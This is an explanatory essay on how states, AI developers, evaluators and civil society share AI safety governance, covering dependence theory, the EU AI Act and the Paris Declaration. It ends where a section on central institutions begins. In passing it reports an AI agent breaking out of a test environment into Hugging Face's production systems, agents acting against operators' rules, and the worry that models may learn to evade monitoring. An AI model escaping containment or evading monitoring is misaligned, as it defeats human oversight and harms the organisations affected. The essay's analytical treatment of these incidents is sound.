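# How states, companies, researchers and civil society can govern AI safety together

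## What each body holds and what it needs from the others

AI safety governance is the set of laws, standards, tests and agreements meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build those models. Governments write the laws that bind the companies, and specialist organisations know how to test the models for dangerous behaviour. Campaign groups, universities and international organisations speak for people who are affected by the technology but otherwise have little say in it.

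States, companies, researchers and civil society cannot govern AI safety alone. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) treat this as a matter of capacity in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, arguing that any government or body that takes on advanced AI will need coalitions with experts in industry, philanthropy, civil society and universities. That claim settles very little until one asks who needs what from whom. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* suggests listing first the actors, then the levers each can pull, and then the ways other actors can influence whether they pull them.

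### Four terms for who decides

A multilateral body, such as the United Nations or the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), has states as its members. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies, researchers or civil society take part, with or without states. Kerry and colleagues give the example of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages internet domain names, whose board answers to "the stakeholders of the internet" and not to any government. The distinction depends on who takes part in the decision, so a UN meeting at which companies may speak but only states may vote is still multilateral. The difference matters politically because the two forms compete. Scholte (2020), in *Multistakeholderism*, describes the multi-stakeholder form as a major alternative to cooperation between governments and sometimes a challenge to it.

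Polycentric governance is governance by several decision centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. The centres can all be of one kind, so a group of regulators who watch each other's rulings is polycentric without being multi-stakeholder. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for it.

A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the term to AI and contrast AI with trade, where the World Trade Organization is the central institution. They cite a Council of Europe inventory of AI governance initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, which lists 154 from national authorities and 166 from international organisations. A regime complex is not necessarily fully polycentric, since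 two institutions can overlap for years and ignore each other.

### What it means to depend on someone

Interdependence is a relation in which each body needs something the other controls and cannot easily get it from anyone else. Both conditions matter, and the sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power on them. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can provide or withhold. It falls as those things become easier for A to get elsewhere, counting whatever it costs to go elsewhere. Emerson then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. With P for power and D for dependence, the relation has two equations:

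Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

On this account, "the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A", and the power of B over A equals the dependence of A on B. Power therefore belongs to a relation, not to an actor. We can't say whether OpenAI is more powerful than the European Commission without specifying over whom, and what each party wants.

The political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and Interdependence*, a standard text first published in the 1970s, add two distinctions. The first is between interdependence and interconnectedness. Two countries that exchange a great deal are merely interconnected if neither would suffer much from a break. They are interdependent if a break would hurt both, though not necessarily equally. The second is between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does to an actor before it has altered its policies. Vulnerability,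 the harm that remains after the actor has adapted, is the better guide to who has power over whom. They imagine two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum and are both hit by a price rise. If only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the two are similarly sensitive, but the other is far more vulnerable.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, needs the developer's cooperation to test some models but not others. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations and marks most of them as partnerships with the developer. The June 2025 entry for DeepSeek and Qwen carries the note "No company involvement". The Chinese developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and test the models. If DeepSeek refused to cooperate, METR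 would lose something but could still test its models. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so METR cannot test the model before release if the developer refuses.

Outside evaluators may need more than a copy of the model. They may also need access to internal systems, which only the developer can give them. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, they might have improved or they might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot show which has happened, because the answer "requires deep access to internal systems".

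### Why mutual need restrains and one-sided need does not

When two bodies depend on each other, neither can hurt the other without also hurting itself. Suppose a developer earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe, where hospitals and banks have built its model into their daily work. The European Commission can threaten to take the model off the market, but this would also harm European hospitals. The developer can threaten to leave, but it would lose a quarter of its revenue. Both threats are credible, but carrying out either would hurt both sides, so they have a reason to bargain first. Emerson insisted that power does not cancel out in a balanced relation like this one, because each party may still have strong power over the other. If Europe brought in only one percent of the revenue, the hospitals would need the model just as much, but the developer could refuse a request and withstand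 the loss of the European market.

Keohane and Nye treat lopsided dependence as a first approximation of who starts with the bargaining advantage. They don't expect it to predict the outcome, since the weaker side may care more about the issue or be more united. Mutual dependence restrains how the parties treat each other, but it doesn't by itself protect anyone else. A government that wants growth and a developer that wants revenue may need each other badly and still agree to skip a test that would have protected a third country.

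Emerson also worked out from his two equations that an unbalanced relation can return to balance in exactly four ways. Each has a counterpart in AI governance.

1. The weaker side can want less. A regulator could give up on tests before release and rely on lawsuits after harm.
2. It can find other sources, as METR can with open weights.
3. The stronger side can come to want more of what the weaker side offers. OpenAI and several other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, and with it accepted independent assessments of their safety controls. That raised their need for assessors.
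4. The stronger side can lose its own alternatives, usually because the weaker parties form a coalition. If every evaluator insisted on the same minimum access, a developer could no longer pick the least demanding one.

### Who holds what

The table sets out the main kinds of body. The European Union appears among the states because its law binds companies directly.

| Kind of body | Current examples | What it holds | What it lacks |
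|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | The models, the records of how they were trained, the engineers who built them | Believable confirmation of their own safety claims; legal permission to sell |
| States | United States, European Union | Law, fines, control of access to the market | The models; enough skilled testers; often their own definition of "safe" |
| Evaluators and researchers | METR, Apollo Research | Testing skill; a view from outside the company | Access by right; any power to stop a release |
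| Civil society | Future of Life Institute, Federation of American Scientists | Public trust and attention | Access; testing laboratories; a right to an answer |
| International bodies | United Nations, OECD | Power to convene; a voice for countries with no frontier developer | Models, testers and authority over companies |

Developers have the models and most of the people who understand them, but they need outsiders to vouch for their claims. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company says it invites outside testers to confirm or add evidence to its safety claims, protect against blind spots and foster trust. These needs are real but less pressing than an evaluator's need for access, because a developer can still release a model without an outside report.

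States have the strongest power to compel companies. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring; another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are binding, and companies can be fined for false or misleading answers. If the answers fall short, the Office can run its own evaluation of the model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

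But legal powers do not give a regulator the knowledge it needs to enforce the rules. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has little control over the definitions it enforces against. Providers decide, partly by their own criteria, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The Office can demand every document and still not learn that someone chose to stop testing early, if no document records it as a choice. To depend less on providers, the Commission is building its own secure test environments, and a panel of independent scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, advises the Office. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

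The American government has the opposite mix, with developers on its soil but little testing capacity. Its testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, puts the centre's funding at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head, and in August Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain systems. It also gets part of its testing skill from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The private firm Scale AI developed the test with the centre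 and ran about 30 frontier models on it. The best answered roughly 67 percent correctly, and models mostly answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

Evaluators and researchers have the skill that both of the others lack, but almost nothing else. Civil society has even less influence, but it can ask awkward questions in public. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sent developers a questionnaire. In its reply, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as outside testers. It also said that assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as final launch candidates. This information is useful, but OpenAI did not have to provide it.

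International bodies can bring everyone together, as the UN now does with a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and can give a principle standing by securing broad agreement on it. They have no models to test and no power to give companies orders, so their decisions take effect at a developer only if a state makes them law or the developer agrees to them.

### One release, step by step

Imagine a Californian developer that has finished training a closed model and wants to sell it in the United States and Europe.

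Developers must provide access before anyone else can test their models. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives an example of full access. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access, depending on what each evaluation needs, to saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and its engineers. The evaluators supply the tests and the people to run them. Apollo, for instance, will look for signs that a model could covertly work against its developer, then check whether existing safeguards would detect it. Governments can add tests that were not in the model's training data. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability or restraint that the test is meant to measure.

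The consequences of a developer's refusal depend on who is asking. The AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, though its power over a model that is not yet on the market is open to dispute. METR can only publish that it had no access. The British AI Security Institute, a government body with a strong testing staff, also relies on developers' consent. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, published on 25 September 2026, Kelly (2026) cited reports that the institute would not get new models from the two companies, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. About two weeks later, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph story that gave another explanation. According to the Telegraph, the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with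 the institute before release, and had now reversed that decision. The White House and the companies had not responded to Reuters when the summary appeared.

If the Telegraph's report is correct, the refusal began with the US government, which was not a party to the testing arrangement. The institute depended on the developers, and the developers depended on the US government, so US pressure on the developers cut off the institute's access. Emerson called relations linked in this way a power network. The institute's budget, about eight times that of the American centre, did not protect it, because it could pay for testers but not for access to the models.

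Hardly anyone formally approves a model's release. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models but does not require a licence before sale. The American framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had completed it in August but had not published it. The developer in this example therefore approves its own release, after considering the evaluators' findings and how regulators might respond. If an evaluator withholds its endorsement, the developer may release the model without it. If the Commission signals that it will restrict the model, the developer could lose a market. The Commission's objection therefore carries more weight, even though the evaluator may well know more about the danger.

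Someone has to monitor a model once it is on sale, and most of the evidence starts with the developer, which has the usage records. American agencies have issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the steps include notifying the government and confirming containment before the agents resume work. The practices are voluntary, although the president's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

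Outsiders sometimes hold evidence as well, usually because an incident has affected them. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, and the Commission judged the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and asked both for more. If a developer doesn't disclose what happened, others may still find out, but only where a victim has good logs or a regulator has the right to ask.

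If the model proves dangerous, the Commission can order its withdrawal from the EU market, but the developer has to carry out the order because only the developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Evaluators supply the evidence that justifies the order, and civil society may press the Commission to issue it. The order applies only in the EU, so a worldwide withdrawal needs action by the American government, a decision by the developer, or an agreement between states, which an international body might host but could not impose. If the developer had published the weights, it could not recall the copies even if it cooperated fully.

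A further difficulty is that the AI Act in principle exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident of 2026, happened during a test, and some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover such incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if the model gets out and affects the EU market. Companies may challenge that reading in court. If they win, states would lack their most forceful lever during testing.

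### Four views and four questions

People who study or practise AI governance disagree about how to arrange these dependencies, and most of their proposals reflect one of four views. One is that many linked bodies, each with its own powers, will govern frontier AI better than any single body could. Another is that the danger requires a central international institution with its own rules and inspectors. A third is that an industry-funded body or private auditors should do the daily work, under a state that can step in when they fail. The fourth is that all states and civil society must take part as equals in making the rules for a technology that affects everyone.

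Four questions divide these views:

1. When several bodies cover the same ground, do they back each other up, or does each leave gaps in the belief that another is watching?
2. Can evaluators be independent of the companies they evaluate?
3. Do voluntary commitments hold once a competitor gains by ignoring them?
4. Can all these bodies act together in an emergency, and can they do it when the governments involved are rivals?

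## The case for many linked bodies

The view that many linked bodies govern best grew out of a dispute over American cities. In the 1950s, a single metropolitan area might have many governments running services side by side, and reformers wanted to merge them into one. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the merged government "Gargantua". They expected it to manage harbours, airports and imported water well but smaller local matters badly. For example, residents might wait two or three years for a pavement even if they were paying for it themselves.

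They thought nobody could say in advance whether many governments would work better than one, because it depended on whether the separate governments competed, made contracts with one another and had some way of resolving their conflicts. Governments that did these things could work as a system with nobody in charge of the whole.

They also separated providing a service from producing it. A government provides a service when it decides that residents should have it and arranges for it, but somebody else can do the work. After the Californian city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, new cities nearby began to buy their services from Los Angeles County. The county sold policing at a set price for each patrol car on continuous duty, including supporting services, so a small city could decide how much policing it wanted without running its own force. Likewise, a state that wants AI models tested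 doesn't have to employ all the testers, as the American testing centre's work with Scale AI shows.

Vincent Ostrom and colleagues argued that competition between governments helps only where the effects of a service stay mostly within the boundaries of the government providing it. A city that discharges its sewage downstream saves money while harming its neighbours, and competition won't stop it. Neither Pasadena nor any other city in southern California could control its smog alone. Counties took over, and when they also proved too small, the state government stepped in. People can use an AI model almost anywhere, so its effects cross boundaries much as smog does. The bodies that govern it would have to cooperate, and rivalry between them might make things worse.

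Elinor Ostrom had worked with Vincent Ostrom and Tiebout as they developed the idea. In the 1970s she and her colleagues tested it by comparing police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. Ostrom (2010) wrote in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* that they never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in direct services to residents. A further study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two departments rarely supplied the same service to the same people, so there was little of the waste that reformers feared. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few producers handled radio communication and crime laboratories. The AI equivalent might be many evaluators who share a few expensive secure testing sites.

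### Four mechanisms

Ostrom's 2010 paper applied the idea to climate change. She wanted a global treaty, but thought that many bodies should act in the meantime because "doing nothing until a global treaty is negotiated maximizes the risk involved for everyone". Most analysts thought that only a treaty would work. They relied on the standard theory of collective action, which predicts that if everyone gains from a costly effort whether or not they contribute, each will leave the effort to others until an outside authority forces them to act. Ostrom replied that the evidence did not support this prediction, since many small and medium-sized groups cooperate even though some of their members free ride. Her case for acting through many bodies before a treaty is agreed rests on four mechanisms.

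One advantage of having several bodies is that they can try different rules at the same time and compare the results. In 2005 representatives of 18 large cities met in London and looked at the results of the city's charge for driving in the centre. Ten American states began auctioning emission permits, which produced information about how such auctions perform. A single authority would have had to pick one scheme, with nothing to compare it against. But bodies can compare results only if someone measures them. Oberlin College knew that its dormitories had cut electricity use by 32 percent after a programme of feedback, education and incentives because researchers had rigorously evaluated the programme. If one AI regulator requires tests before release and another relies on incident reports, a third can learn from them only if both publish their findings in a comparable form.

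Having many linked bodies also makes it easier to use local knowledge. Climate change affects places differently, depending on their geography, their economy and how well they have prepared, and the people who live there know things that a distant authority doesn't. With AI, the relevant knowledge is often professional. A medicines regulator knows which wrong answers from a model could kill a patient, and a bank supervisor knows which automated trades could spread a panic. Neither would know much about whether a model can escape from a test environment.

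Trust is the mechanism Ostrom cared about most. People make a sacrifice when they believe most others are making it too, and they come to believe this by dealing with the same partners repeatedly. Each partner builds a reputation and can return the others' cooperation. In laboratory experiments, anonymous players who shared a resource took too much of it. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more in total, although game theory predicts that talk without enforcement changes nothing. Laws also need trust, since enforcement costs much less when the people bound by a rule think it is fair and believe others are obeying it.

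Finally, many bodies can act before everyone agrees. Ostrom pointed out that much climate action also brings local benefits. Better insulation lowers a family's heating bill, and less traffic gives a city cleaner air. More than 1,000 American mayors pledged to cut emissions by at least 5 percent from 1990 levels without waiting for a treaty. Some AI safety work also benefits those who do it. A developer that guards its model weights against theft protects the public and its own investment, and a government that builds a testing team learns about the models its own ministries use.

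The climate comparison fails in one important way, though, because safe AI releases don't add up as emission cuts do. Each tonne that London doesn't emit lowers the total by a tonne, whatever Houston does. But if nine AI developers test carefully and a tenth releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the care of the nine does little for the victims. Trial and error also depends on people being able to survive the errors and learn from them, which is a fair assumption for fraud, bad medical advice and most break-ins, but a poor one for the worst cases. In those cases, the argument for many linked bodies has to rest on how well they are connected, since having more of them doesn't help much.

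Ostrom herself listed five problems: polluting activity moves to places with laxer rules, policies conflict, certifiers do poor work, firms game the system, and some parties free ride. She cited a study of 93 randomly chosen projects that had applied for carbon credits. In most of them, the consultants hired to check the claims lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case. She also described factories that seem to have made a greenhouse gas mainly to be paid for destroying it, since the credits could earn them almost twice as much as the refrigerant they sold. "Self-organized, polycentric systems are not a panacea!" she wrote, but added that some of these problems would also arise under a treaty.

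### The conditions

Carlisle and Gruby, who study the governance of natural resources, asked in 2019 when polycentric arrangements deliver their promised benefits: adaptability, rules that suit the local situation, and a lower risk of total failure because other bodies can carry on when one breaks down. Many polycentric arrangements perform badly, so Carlisle and Gruby listed seven conditions that make the benefits more likely. The table gives each condition in plain words, with a rough judgement of how well AI governance meets it.

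| Condition | AI governance in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The centres use different kinds of rules | Met: binding law in the EU, a voluntary federal framework in the United States |
| They exist at several levels and in several jurisdictions | Met: companies, states, the EU, the G7 and the UN are all active |
| Their authority covers the same ground as the problem | Weak: an EU order stops at the EU's border, and lawyers dispute whether it reaches testing before release |
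| General rules and norms apply across the system | Weak: many governments share broad principles, but terms and definitions differ |
| Links between levels let the centres deliberate and learn | Partly met: government testing bodies have an international network |
| Someone can hold the centres to account | Uneven: strong inside the EU, much weaker where commitments are voluntary |
| There are formal and informal ways of settling conflicts | Weak between countries: American and European AI regulators have no common tribunal |

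AI governance best meets the conditions on number and variety, and is weakest on coverage and settling disputes, so the number of initiatives is a poor guide to whether the system works. SESYNC, an American research centre for environmental problems, also lists adequate time and resources as a requirement in its explainer on polycentric governance. The thinly funded American testing centre may not have them.

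### The argument applied to AI

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick judged in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex instead and gave three reasons why it would suit AI.

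Governing AI safety involves work too varied for one organisation, since explaining the science to governments has little in common with restraining military uses. With several bodies, membership can also differ by task. Some work needs every state, some is feasible only among like-minded countries that have the relevant technology, and some needs companies and civil society as full members. A regime complex, or set of linked bodies, can also start without a treaty. States can begin with declarations and other non-binding agreements, which existing organisations gradually build into their work.

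Klein and Patrick also acknowledge drawbacks in their Carnegie Endowment paper. If nobody coordinates the bodies, they can duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one body's answer can take the question to whichever body is most likely to give the answer it wants, a practice known as forum shopping. Klein and Patrick recommend that countries agree on common principles early and bring rivals in where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

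Roberts and co-authors reached a similar position in 2024, though they were more pessimistic. They described the existing regime complex as weak, and thought that rivalry between states and poorly functioning international institutions were obstacles to a strong new central body. They therefore recommended improving coordination among existing institutions and increasing their capacity. Their argument is largely about feasibility, so much of it would no longer apply if a disaster made the great powers willing to accept inspectors.

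In their Brookings paper, Kerry and colleagues make the bolder claim that a central body would be the wrong design for AI even if states could agree on one. They compare governance to the internet, which reroutes traffic when a link fails. Having several bodies work on the same problem, though it might look wasteful, provides natural experiments in which some efforts do better than expected and others fail without bringing down the rest. They think ICANN's history shows that such an arrangement can last. A US agency originally appointed its board, and the corporation kept running after the US government gave up its role. They concede that AI raises many more policy questions than domain names do, and that the internet's open design also spread harmful material and forced engineers to add security later.

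The comparison with the internet has another weakness. Internet equipment built to common protocols forwards data automatically, but a safety report that a developer sends to Brussels reaches Tokyo only if someone has both the right and a reason to forward it. People have to build the links between governance bodies one at a time, often against the wishes of whoever holds the information.

The longest treatment of the subject is *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI. Its abstract names three kinds of change that any design must survive: people will use AI in new ways, AI will alter international law itself, and the politics among institutions will shift. An arrangement built around today's models could soon be out of date. Maas, Cihon and Kemp had earlier examined the case for a central body. The book gives policymakers ways to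 judge whether a set of institutions is effective, resilient and coherent, rather than a blueprint for either a central body or many linked ones. It also notes that a polycentric arrangement leaves room for institutions to experiment and learn from each other.

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, his October review of the book, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) admires its range but asks who is supposed to carry out its proposals. He counted more than 400 uses of "we" in some 600 pages about architecture, but no mention of an architect. Explaining why the world needs AI governance doesn't explain why the people with power would create it. In his view, a few companies make many of the decisions that matter most, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to keeping their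 own digital laws in line with international law but only asked companies to respect human rights.

Chesterman thinks states still have some power. The United States, for example, can restrict exports of the chips that developers need. But an election can take such power away. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Chesterman suggests Maas might reply that he was writing about the technology, not the companies behind it.

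That reply would not be enough to defend the wider argument. If Emerson is right, a body has power over a developer only if the developer needs something from it, so adding forums that developers can safely ignore would change nothing. A central agency would also have to get companies to obey, so Chesterman's criticism doesn't favour centralisation either. It does mean that a system of many bodies needs some way for one body's work to affect decisions inside a company.

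### How bodies connect

International organisations can use orchestration to try to change the behaviour of companies or states they cannot command. The political scientists Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl use the term for a soft, indirect form of governing. The organisation looks for an intermediary that has similar goals and something the organisation lacks, such as expertise or access, and offers it money, information or public recognition. The intermediary then works on the target. In delegation, by contrast, the organisation hands over authority and can take it back. An orchestrator has given the intermediary no authority that it could take back, so the arrangement lasts only while the two want roughly the same thing.

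In the Hiroshima AI Process, for example, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI but had no staff to follow it up. The OECD now runs a reporting framework in which companies describe how they manage risk. Neither body can order a company to file a report, but both can make it obvious when one hasn't.

Mutual recognition goes further, since it changes what a company has to do. If Japan's regulator recognises Singapore's test, a developer whose model was tested in Singapore doesn't need to repeat the test to sell it in Japan. The regulators must first agree on what they are measuring, which tests measure it and who may certify the result. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes an April meeting of officials and experts who arrived at much the same requirements: common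 vocabulary, benchmarks and procedures for checking conformity.

Singapore shows how a country might begin. It runs a scheme that matches companies with outside testers who check for specific problems, such as invented answers or discrimination in hiring. Demand was strong enough that Singapore added a programme to accredit the testers. Accreditation matters because a country that recognises foreign tests is also exposed to any carelessness in them.

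Some participants at the meeting wanted an easier step first, a published map of how the requirements of different frameworks correspond. A company that follows the American government's guide to AI risk could then see which parts of the G7 code or of an international management standard it already satisfies. They said organisations now spend much of their effort reconciling overlapping requirements instead of improving safety, and that this burdens small organisations most. Others warned that harmonisation can lower everyone's requirements to match the weakest rule. One participant suggested treating technical and legal questions differently. Systems that exchange data need the same format, but two legal systems can keep different rules as long as a company can obey both.

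The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Its *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly with Microsoft, proposes terms for how governance documents relate to each other. An "anchor" is an instrument that gives other efforts their foundation, and a "hook" is one that builds from an anchor towards another subject or level of detail. The same document can be both. For example, the Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for other instruments on identifying and managing risk, and it becomes a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in EU law. A developer could then reuse what it wrote for a voluntary report when preparing the documents the law requires.

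These labels help people see where a connection exists or is missing, but they don't create one. A standard can cite a UN principle without giving anyone a duty to follow it. Participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe also worried about "anchor inflation", where so many documents count as foundations that the word no longer helps anyone decide what to build on. Several thought that the OECD's AI principles and its definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor. A legal hook needs a rule that attaches consequences to following or ignoring the cited document, and European law has one.

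### From a European law to a company's test

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the AI Act by far the world's most comprehensive legal framework on AI. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to the companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

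Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such risk when the computation used for training exceeds 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The Act words these duties broadly. For example, it requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying which protections engineers should install.

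The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics, civil society groups and representatives of member states, according to the Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then approved it. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, classes the Code as "co-regulatory" because private and public bodies make the rules together. The arrangement was almost new to EU law, which had used the term "code of practice" in this way only for official statistics.

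A company that signs the part on safety and security must write down its approach to severe risks and decide in advance what level of risk it will not accept. It tests the model against those limits and sends the AI Office a report when it brings the model to market. After a serious incident, it must make a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI accepted only the part on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has every duty in the Act, but must show its compliance by other adequate means, while a signatory can point to the Code. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and that other companies may face more questions.

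The Code is partly a stopgap. Under EU product law, legislators have for decades stated what a product must achieve, and private bodies have written standards that show how. For AI, the main bodies are CEN and CENELEC, associations of national standards organisations. The Commission asks for a standard, committees of experts negotiate the text, and the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a standard listed there gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator starts by assuming that the company has met the duties the standard covers. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code until such a standard exists.

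This gives private committees a good deal of influence over public law. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants said civil society and small organisations find it hard to take part in international standards work. European AI standards might also become the norm worldwide, although outsiders can do little to shape them. Participants disagreed about whether to write human rights into technical standards. One thought that standards win acceptance across borders because they avoid politics, and another replied that the people who write them cannot ignore human rights law.

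The Commission, the last body in the chain, can now enforce the duties. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and may consider the provider's commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

A developer might sign the Code, promise a set of tests and then skip half of them to meet a release date. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but the developer would lose its easiest way to prove that it obeyed the Act, and the Commission could demand its records. If the developer could not show in some other way that it had evaluated the model properly, the Commission could fine it for breaking the Act. Neither the Code nor the Act would do much alone, because the Code spells out what the Act requires and the Act gives companies a reason to take the Code seriously.

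The chain is a partial answer to Chesterman, since a company can now lose money for not running an internal test. But that still depends on the Commission finding out, and Martino Lena's doubts about how much a provider's documents reveal apply here too. If the Code's drafters overlooked a danger, every signatory may overlook it too, which would be a common-cause failure.

The chain may also be less polycentric than it seems. Several bodies write the rules, but the rules matter because one public authority can punish those who break them. A defender of central authority could fairly cite this as support. Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that the Commission could not have written the tests without outside experts, and that its power ends at the EU's borders. For the rules to have force elsewhere, other governments must attach their own consequences to breaking them.

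### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a joint declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text, which could serve as a summary of the polycentric view, since the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

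The signatories made three main commitments:

1. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks or weapons and loss of control. They will publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
2. They accept that every actor is responsible according to its role. Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They will also build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.
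3. They will share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Two of these promises would fill gaps described earlier. One is a standard format for evaluation results, without which nobody can compare Ostrom's parallel experiments. The other is the ability to shut down a model during training, a stage where how far the AI Act applies is disputed. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved in the July break-in, both signed.

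The wording on other points is much softer. Developers support outside evaluation only as far as it is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which could mean nothing changes. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and it assigns no one to check whether the signatories keep their commitments.

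Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that an agreement without enforcement, and without regulators to follow it up, "will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." He did not object to the agreement's content, and he granted that a non-binding statement shows where the Canadian government stands, but he said it cannot replace serious regulation.

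Defenders of many linked bodies reply, while conceding much of the criticism, that on Ostrom's reasoning the alternative in November was no agreement, since a binding treaty would have taken years to negotiate. The Carnegie Endowment paper treats non-binding declarations as a normal first stage, and even Chesterman points out that human rights norms began with commitments that many states accepted because they required little. The declaration's signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so a government can give the promise force by adopting such standards and enforcing them.

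That reply is strongest in Finland, France and the Netherlands, where the AI Act already binds the companies and the Commission can fine them. A developer that breaks its promise to disclose a model's known risks may also be breaking EU law. The reply is weaker in Canada, where Martin-Bariteau complains that the government has not backed such promises with regulators. The declaration will be enforceable there only if Parliament makes it so.

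## The case for a central international institution

Supporters of a central institution think international promises will stay as weak as those in the Paris Declaration as long as each country does its own enforcing. They want one international body with authority over the standards that frontier developers everywhere must meet and over verifying whether states and companies comply.

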